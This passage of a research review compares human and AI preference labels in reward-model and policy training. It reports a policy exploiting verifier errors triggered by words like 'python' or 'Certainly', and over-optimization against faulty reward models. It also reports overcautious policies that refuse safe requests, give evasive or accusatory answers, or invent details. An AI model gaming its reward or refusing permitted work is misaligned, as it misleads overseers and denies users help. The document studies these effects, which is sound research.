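The effect of systematic errors depended mainly on whether the policy could learn to trigger them, and those it couldn't exploit acted much like noise. In one case, weak tests that accepted some incorrect programs raised the policy's training reward by 8.4 points but changed its score on separate problems by only 0.2, and the errors didn't become more common during 800 training steps. Accuracy fell gradually as more answer keys were wrong, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

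Errors that the policy could exploit did far more damage. When a verifier wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python", the share of problems the policy solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar error, triggered by opening with "Certainly", held that share at 64.3%. An error that was common at the start but that the policy could not reliably produce did less damage than a rare one that it could.

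A language model can probably exploit a labeler's preference for padding and a confident tone, because both are easy to produce. It would gain much less from a rater's mistaken belief about one historical date, which affects few responses. Preference labels also pass through a reward model, which averages out some errors and adds others, so effect sizes from verifier studies may not apply to preference training.

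Gupta and Joshi also describe attempts to repair verifiers. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, often because the checker missed answers in a different format or notation. Having a small model recheck the rejections raised the trained policy's score from 51.8 to 54.5. In another study, a much more accurate verifier improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Removing many errors can therefore improve the policy only modestly if it was not exploiting them.

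### Why the studies disagree

The experiments disagree partly because they use different measures. Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on which response scores higher, so it can stay steady while confidence and score gaps shrink. A win rate depends on the responses the policy generates, which may be unlike any in the held-out pairs.

The harm from flipped labels also depends on the amount of optimization. In AlpacaFarm, it became clear only as the reward model chose among more and more responses. Gao and colleagues trained directly on pairs sampled from the starting model, which gave the policy less opportunity to find unusual responses that a faulty reward model would overrate. A flip rate that looks harmless after light training could cause over-optimization with more training.

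The same flip rate can also represent different kinds and amounts of error. Uniform flips reverse many clear preferences, while people make more of their mistakes on close pairs. The labels in Gao and colleagues' clean condition matched the judge perfectly, whereas HH-RLHF already contained human errors. If 25% of its labels were wrong at the start, flipping 20% of all the labels at random would raise the error rate to about 35%, close to the range where the win rate in Gao and colleagues' study began to fall steeply.

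## Models trained on AI labels against models trained on human labels

If random mistakes by human raters badly damage assistants, replacing the raters with a more consistent AI labeler should produce a clearly better policy. Lee and colleagues tested this at Google in 2023 and published the final version in 2024. Their models are several generations old, but the experiment is still useful because people and an AI model labeled the same pairs of responses, and people then judged the resulting policies.

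### Two sets of labels for the same pairs

The researchers trained policies for three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For summaries, they used 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected from people. For each kind of dialogue, they used more than 40,000 comparisons from Anthropic.

1. They kept the original human labels in one copy of each dataset and had PaLM 2 L relabel the pairs in another.
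2. They trained a reward model on each copy, using PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model in the family.
3. They trained a PaLM 2 XS policy against each reward model with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.
4. From each training run, they took four saved versions of the policy with high reward model scores. An AI model estimated how often each one beat the starting model, and the researchers read about a dozen responses before choosing a version.
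5. People ranked the responses from the different policies, without ties. For harmless dialogue, they instead marked each response as harmless or harmful.

Three raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of responses. Their agreement on the rankings was 0.6–0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Comparison | Result | After correcting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF against starting model | 71% | 59% |
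| Summaries: RLHF against starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF against starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF against RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless responses: starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless responses: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless responses: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

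On summaries and helpful dialogue, the RLAIF and RLHF policies were statistically tied. On harmless dialogue, the RLAIF policy was significantly better.

The length correction matters most for summaries. The RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and the RLHF summaries 161, compared with 132 for the starting model. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the winner from the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for summaries of equal length. This removed more than half of each policy's advantage over the starting model. Longer summaries can cover more of a post, so the correction may discount some real quality along with a bias toward length.

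The harmless rate doesn't measure whether a response was useful, and a refusal counts as harmless. Since AI labelers tend to judge refusals more favorably than people do, part of the RLAIF policy's 12-point lead could come from refusing more often.

Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences. After they corrected for length, neither AI labels nor human labels produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model.

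The researchers read the summaries and noticed different faults in the two policies' writing. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that wasn't in the post. People who didn't know which policy wrote each summary then ranked 70 pairs for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the researchers found no significant difference. A test of that size can miss a lead of about ten percentage points.

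### More accurate reward models without better policies

The reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices on held-out pairs more accurately than those trained on AI labels. On summaries, they matched 79.3% of choices, compared with 74.2% for the AI-label models. The figures were 76.0% and 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% and 69.7% for harmlessness.

The gap on summaries is larger than the test shows, because the human choices in the test contain mistakes too. If each rater is right on about 85% of pairs, as the earlier calculation from agreement rates suggests, the reward model trained on human labels would be right on about 91% of pairs and the one trained on AI labels on about 84%. The model trained on human labels would therefore make roughly half as many mistakes, but the two policies still tied.

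One possible explanation is that the test favored the reward model trained on human labels. The same group of raters produced both its training labels and the test labels, so the model could learn preferences specific to those raters or their instructions. Learning these preferences would raise its accuracy on the test without making the policy's summaries more appealing to the people who later judged them.

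The test also used responses from older models, and a policy's responses change during training. Reward models that perform differently on ordinary pairs may be equally good or bad at judging the new responses. In the ensemble experiments described earlier, accuracy on held-out labels also poorly predicted how a reward model behaved under optimization.

The way Lee and colleagues chose the final policies may also have narrowed the gap. They used an AI model to help select the version of the RLHF policy that people judged, so that policy did not depend on human feedback alone.

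PaLM 2 L produced two sets of AI labels for summaries, one with a plain prompt and the other with detailed instructions and written reasoning.

| Labeling prompt | Labels matching human choices | Reward model accuracy | Win rate against starting model | Win rate against the other policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1% | 77.9% | 63% | 41% |
| Detailed, with reasoning | 78.0% | 74.2% | 67% | 59% |

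Labels from the detailed prompt matched human choices more closely, but the reward model trained on them was less accurate. The policy trained with that reward model was still the better one, though correcting for length reduced its lead from 59% to 55%.

The first reversal may have arisen because Lee and colleagues measured the labels and the reward models on different pairs. They left low-confidence pairs out of the label test, and the plain prompt may have done better on those. Written reasoning may also produce judgments that are hard for a small reward model to imitate. Bai and colleagues found that it can also make the labels more extreme, which loses information about close pairs. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and Lee and colleagues caution that they compared only two policies.

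### How much the win rate depended on the labeler

Lee and colleagues also replaced PaLM 2 L with PaLM 2 XS as the labeler for summaries. The smaller model's labels matched human choices about 15 percentage points less often, and the accuracy of the reward model trained on them fell from 74.2% to 66.4%.

The policy trained on the smaller model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the larger model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. After correcting for length, both win rates were 59%. If such a large drop in label quality barely changes the win rate, the win rate can't be a sensitive measure of the harm done by mistakes in human labels.

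This seems to conflict with the prompt experiment, where labels only 1.9 points closer to human choices led to a clear preference for one policy. Random variation between training runs could explain part of both results. The policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt beat the starting model 71% of the time in the main comparison and 67% of the time in the prompt experiment.

The starting model may have been easy to improve. Lee and colleagues had trained it to imitate the summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts. Evaluators preferred the RLAIF and RLHF summaries to those human-written ones 79% and 80% of the time. If the starting model had learned to write mediocre summaries, even a labeler of middling accuracy could have helped improve it.

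Removing the reward model made a bigger difference than replacing human labelers with an AI model. In direct RLAIF, PaLM 2 XS scored each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the policy learned from those scores. Evaluators preferred this policy 60% of the time over one trained with the same labeler and a reward model, or 56% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model reproduced the labeler's judgments imperfectly and became outdated as the policy's responses changed.

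### Constitutional AI and evasive answers

In an earlier comparison, from 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic compared an RLHF policy trained entirely on human labels with a constitutional policy that used AI labels for harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with pairs of models and picked the better response at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players.

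The constitutional policies scored significantly higher on harmlessness than the RLHF policies. They were also less harmful than RLHF policies that were equally helpful.

The better results of the policy trained on AI labels can't be attributed to labeling consistency, because the two policies also had different goals. The RLHF policy was trained on older human labels that probably favored evasive answers, but the crowdworkers who judged it followed new instructions to prefer engaging ones.

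Under the new instructions, the RLHF policy's harmlessness score fell late in training, which the researchers attribute to increasingly evasive answers. The same policy kept improving on a separate scale that measured only how harmful its responses were.

The constitutional policy also began as a model that had learned from rewritten, less harmful answers, while the RLHF policy began as a pretrained model. Some of the improvement therefore came before training on any preference labels.

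The AI labels also had systematic faults. When overtrained, the constitutional policy became too harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help. A more repeatable labeler would not have solved the problem, because the problem came from which answers the reward model scored highly.

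### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI compared human safety labels with a much more detailed set of rules. They wanted a model to refuse unsafe requests briefly and politely, and to answer safe requests that sound dangerous.

They divided the desired behavior into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response contains judgmental language". An AI grader estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. The researchers added these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

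$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the probability that statement $i$ is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. The researchers also calculated the probability that a response belonged to broader classes such as "ideal" and "unacceptable", and included these in the sum. To set the weights, they generated one ideal response and three worse ones for each prompt, then minimized

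$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

This loss is zero when the better response scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If the better response scores 2.0 and the worse one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, so training adjusts the weights to widen the gap.

For the human baseline, annotators with several months' experience in similar work rated four responses to each prompt from 1 to 7. They had detailed guidelines, so both methods used written rules. The largest policies scored as follows when researchers judged them.

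| Policy | Avoided disallowed content | Didn't refuse safe requests | Combined F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness training only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights safety and usefulness equally. The policy trained on human safety labels had a lower F1 than the one with no safety training. But a developer who cared mainly about avoiding disallowed content would rank the policy trained on human labels first.

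Much of the excess refusal came from the choice of responses rather than from wrong labels. In the first run with human data, the policy refused every safe request in the test. Mu and colleagues found that the comparisons for safe requests contained too few low-rated refusals to teach the reward model that refusing was wrong, even if every label was correct. They had to repair the data before training the baseline in the table.

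The annotators made at least one systematic mistake that a clear rule could prevent. For requests about self-harm, some preferred responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

The two policies also differed in how strongly safety feedback affected their training. Human safety comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's data, while the rules contributed directly to the reward for every safety-related response. The policies also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning. Without the AI-written examples, the rule-based policy refused more safe requests.

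The smallest AI grader judged about 44% of the statements correctly, and the largest about 94%. Policies trained with larger, more accurate graders refused fewer safe requests, but grader size had little effect on how often they produced disallowed content.

### Labelers that know more than the policy

A stronger model may supply better labels because it knows more, whether or not it is more consistent. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this advantage without human labels, asking whether a strong model is more useful for labeling responses or for writing them.

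Developers at the time commonly trained a policy on answers from GPT-3.5 and then on preference labels from GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues found that the labels raised win rates by more than 10 points for most starting models. But a policy trained on GPT-4's answers alone did at least as well, and training it on GPT-4's labels afterward brought little or no gain.

The labels mostly made up for weak example answers, so a policy trained on AI labels can look much better than its starting model even when label quality is only part of the reason. The reference summaries in Lee and colleagues' experiment may have had a similar effect, although people wrote them.

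The policy's abilities also limited how much the labels could improve it. Sharma and colleagues trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on preference labels, then repeated the training with each model using the other's response pairs.

| Model being trained | Win rate with Llama's response pairs | Win rate with Mistral's response pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

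Changing the model moved the win rate by more than 23 points, while changing the pairs moved it by less than 3. If a small policy is already close to the best it can do, training it on human labels or AI labels will lead to about the same performance.

Sharma and colleagues used the same model to supply the labels and judge the results, which should have favored models trained on those labels. They also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People may find it hard to write an excellent answer but easy to recognize one, so human preference labels can add something that human-written examples lack.

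### A comparison from classifier training in 2026

Text classifiers offer a cleaner comparison because researchers can test them on known labels and skip reinforcement learning. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. They used labels from crowdworkers, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or an open Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters.

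People and models answered the same two yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier ten times each and compared their predictions with the majority choice of several crowdworkers. The table shows average macro-F1 scores across the four classifiers. Macro-F1 gives both categories equal weight.

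| Training labels | Number of labels | Average score (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | 0.732 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | 0.710 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | 0.735 |

With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels and those trained on crowdworker labels performed almost equally well, although each training comment had only one human label and the crowdworkers often disagreed (alpha was 0.43–0.49). The larger set of GPT-5.2 labels did better with three of the four classifiers and cost $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. Much of the advantage of AI labels therefore came from being cheap enough to buy in larger numbers.

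The classifiers scored almost the same, but those trained on AI labels were more often confident in their mistakes. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2–14% of their errors, compared with 11–30% for those trained on the larger set of GPT-5.2 labels and 21–39% for those trained on the larger set of Qwen3.5 labels. A website that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss more of the errors made by classifiers trained on AI labels.

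The AI labelers also shared a systematic error, if the crowdworkers' labels are taken as correct. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 labeled comments about border control as hostile more often than the crowdworkers did, by 49 and 55 percentage points respectively. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall score much.

Changing the instructions affected the results more than switching from crowdworkers to GPT-5.2 did. When Hakimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a single overall question instead of two, the scores of classifiers trained on 3,800 of its labels fell by 0.018 to 0.050. Crowdworkers had also agreed poorly in an early test with a single question. A team that replaces people with an AI model and rewrites the instructions at once can't tell which change helped.

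### Combining human and AI labels

Developers can combine human and AI labels. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, and the resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy that used only human labels. Evaluators had no significant preference between the two policies.

If human and AI mistakes were independent, adding the AI labels should have supplied extra information. But the human dataset was already large, so that information may have had little value. PaLM 2's systematic errors could also have canceled some of the benefit. Lee and colleagues suggest it might work better to collect far more AI labels than human ones, or to train on AI labels first and then collect human labels on the improved policy's responses.

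Mu and colleagues had more success using AI feedback to correct a known fault. The reward model trained on human safety labels had made the policy too cautious, so they added their rule-based rewards to that model. In tests on a smaller policy, this reduced refusals of safe requests by 16%. Their rules targeted a specific problem, whereas Lee and colleagues had the AI make the same general judgment as human labelers about which summary was better.

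In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024), a relatively weak model learns from a labeled dataset and then labels a much larger set of unlabeled pairs. If people supplied the original labels, such a model could average out some of their random mistakes but would probably learn their systematic ones.

### What changed besides consistency

The table lists what else differed in the four experiments that used both human and AI labels. The experiment by Sharma and colleagues used no human labels.

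| Study | Labeler knowledge | Written rules | Form of the labels | Number of labels | Other training differences | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L, much larger than the policy; human raters from earlier projects | Separate instructions for people and the model | Human: one choice. AI: probabilities averaged over both orders | Same | Reward models for summaries had different starting points | People, with no ties allowed for summaries and helpfulness |
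| Bai and colleagues | Language model; crowdworkers | AI: 16 principles. Human: older instructions that probably rewarded evasion | Human: one choice. AI: probabilities | 182,831 AI harmlessness labels; human labels from an earlier collection | Only the constitutional policy first learned from rewritten answers | Crowdworkers told to prefer engaging answers |
| Mu and colleagues | Grader about the size of GPT-4; experienced annotators | Detailed rules for both, which the grader applied one at a time | Human: ratings turned into comparisons. AI: probabilities added to the reward | Human: four rated responses per prompt. AI: 518 human-labeled responses to tune the grader, plus generated examples | Different example answers | Researchers who knew the safety policy well |
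| Hakimi and colleagues | GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5; crowdworkers | Same two questions | Yes or no for both | Same in one test; 6.5 times as many AI labels in another | Same classifiers | Majority of crowdworkers |

The classifier study controlled the most variables, but a classifier doesn't search for responses that exploit mistakes in its labels, as a policy can. Among the policy experiments, Lee and colleagues' is the closest to a fair comparison of labelers, but its AI labels were soft and balanced for response order, both of which should have helped the RLAIF policy. If the AI labels' consistency also helped, either something else canceled these advantages or none of them mattered much.

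Whether evaluators rate or rank responses can also affect the result. Bansal and colleagues found that when people or AI models rated two responses separately and also ranked them directly, the two judgments conflicted on 60% of comparisons. The format also changed which trained models seemed better. Lee and colleagues used rankings for the two tasks that ended in a tie and separate judgments for harmlessness, where the RLAIF policy won, so the format may partly explain that win.

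### What a tie cannot show

A head-to-head win rate of 50% doesn't rule out a real difference between the two policies. If it came from 500 prompts with one vote on each, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, so the true win rate could be 54%, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 0.16. The RLHF policy's 73% win rate over the starting model on summaries corresponds to a gap of 0.99. The two policies could therefore differ by about a sixth of the benefit of preference training, or by more than a third if that benefit is measured by the length-corrected win rate of 61%.

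Forcing evaluators to pick a winner also moves the win rate toward 50%. Lee and colleagues noticed that the two policies often wrote similar summaries. Suppose the summaries are nearly identical for 40% of posts, and one policy is better on 60% of the others. Its overall win rate will be 56%. If evaluators also choose wrongly at random 15% of the time, it will fall to about 54%.

Gains and losses can also cancel out, so that the win rate hides the benefit of consistent labels. Suppose more consistent labels improve a policy's responses to 20% of prompts, while the AI labeler's biases make the policy's responses to another 20% worse. If evaluators pick the better response 80% of the time on those prompts and are evenly split on the rest, the win rate is 50%, the same as if consistency had made no difference.

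Human and AI labelers also share some preferences, such as a liking for lists. If both reward the same mistake, replacing people with an AI model leaves that mistake in the labels. Evaluators who share the preference will reward it in both policies. Each policy will then beat the starting model and tie with the other, so the win rates will not reveal the mistake, even if it is serious.

Confident falsehoods are a likely example, because crowdworkers often fail to notice them. An evaluator who doesn't check facts will miss them in both policies' responses. Lee and colleagues observed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details. A general preference test can overlook this kind of difference, but their follow-up was too small to show whether the difference was real.

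Better results from AI labels are just as hard to interpret. The RLAIF policy's higher harmless rate could come from PaLM 2's knowledge, its instructions, its greater tolerance for refusals or its consistency.

The tie on summaries is also limited evidence about random error because the dataset was so large. If each human label had a 15% chance of being wrong, the theoretical bound suggests that the 92,000 labels carried about as much information as 45,000 perfect ones. Reward models in the earlier label-flipping experiments came close to full accuracy with only a fraction of their data, so losing half the information may have made little difference here.
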